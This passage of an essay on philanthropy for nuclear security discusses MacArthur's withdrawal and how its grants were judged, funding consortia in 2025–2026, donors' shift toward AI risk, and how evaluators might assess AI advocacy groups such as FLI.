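Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, are also fairly sympathetic to funders who leave. Foundations have boards and formal procedures, and must weigh visible needs against what their money seems to achieve. The number of foundations making grants in international security had already fallen from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Persbo and Seyle think the arms-control community failed to adapt as donors asked harder questions about results, but they note that MacArthur dropped its objectives when it could have revised them. Both work for PAX sapiens, which funds nuclear work and runs some of its own, so they have an interest in persuading donors to return.

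The test was a fair way to judge the strategy but a poor way to judge the grants. Suppose governments would have abandoned five agreements without the grantees' work, and abandoned four with it. An evaluator would see a regime weakened by the loss of four agreements, and the fifth would seem never to have been in danger. Work that limits damage nearly always looks like failure when evaluators compare the result with the past instead of with what would have happened without that work.

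The test was an even weaker reason to leave the field. Showing that one strategy won't produce a particular agreement by 2030 doesn't mean that other nuclear work is worth less than work on homelessness or climate change. To judge that, MacArthur would have needed to compare the size of the benefits, which is the most uncertain input in the worked estimate and which ORS Impact hadn't examined.

A better test would set modest targets in advance and look for direct evidence that the funding made a difference. If a foundation pays for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, it could ask officials on both sides whether they used what they learned, and whether they could have learned it another way. It could also decide beforehand to stop funding the talks if most officials said they had not used what they learned. Officials might be too polite or too secretive to answer frankly,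 but their answers would still be better evidence of the talks' effect than the absence of a nuclear war that year.

### Nuclear money in 2025 and 2026

The Carnegie Corporation of New York now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It says it has spent about $180 million since 1983, not adjusted for inflation. The MacArthur Foundation spent more than half that amount in under six years.

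In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, committed $10.2 million over two years to a joint fund. The first round drew more than 500 applicants, and twelve projects shared just over $5 million, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins consortium to reduce nuclear dangers*. The Swedish foundation then joined the fund.

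Carnegie made separate grants worth $3.2 million that October for research on how AI, space technology and other new technologies affect nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025)). These sums don't cover the whole field, but the joint fund's roughly $5 million a year is much less than MacArthur used to give. ICAN estimates that governments spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025 (Defense Daily's *U.S., Other Powers Increased Spending On Nuclear Weapons In 2025*), about 2,500 times Toma's figure for yearly philanthropic spending before MacArthur left.

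The joint fund opened a second round in April 2026, with grants of $50,000 to $1 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) requires applicants to show a "clear, plausible link" between their work and lower risk. This is much easier to satisfy than MacArthur's test, because a project needs a believable theory of change but doesn't have to put the world on course for a treaty by a certain date. But a good writer can make almost any link sound plausible. Persbo and Seyle hope the fund's members will compare theories of change and share what they learn, which would help if they also publish the failures.

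Funders still define success loosely. McKeon told Axios that for Carnegie, success in nuclear policy "means long-term investment", which describes a funder's contribution rather than its results. Founders Pledge claims that its grants restarted important conversations between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability and new threats. That would be valuable, but such talks are private, so outsiders can't easily check who restarted them or whether they would have resumed anyway.

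Other donors have moved towards AI. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for work on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That is $20 million a year, nearly six times what it used to spend on nuclear security. Hewlett wants its grantees to work with technology companies while staying independent of them, so groups that campaign for a ban on superintelligence are unlikely to get much of the money.

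### Evaluating AI campaigns

AI advocacy groups are hard to evaluate for the same reasons as nuclear ones, and for a few others. Evaluators of nuclear work can at least count warheads and treaties, but there is no agreed measure of the risk from superintelligence. Some people also think that slowing AI down would itself do harm, so they would see FLI's successes as harmful.

An evaluator could still study particular episodes, such as FLI's work on the EU's AI Act. That would mean collecting every draft, finding the first one that mentions general-purpose models, and asking the officials who wrote those clauses where they got the idea. The evaluator should also talk to lobbyists on the other side, who have no reason to exaggerate FLI's influence. FLI probably made little difference if the officials had the idea before its comments arrived, and more if they copied its arguments about small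 European firms.

An evaluation also depends on someone wanting to know the results. Hewlett and MacArthur paid for evaluations of their own programmes, and ORS Impact gave both some unwelcome findings. FLI has no major outside funder to press it to do the same. It could still commission an independent evaluation and promise in advance to publish it, and it could easily afford one at its current spending.
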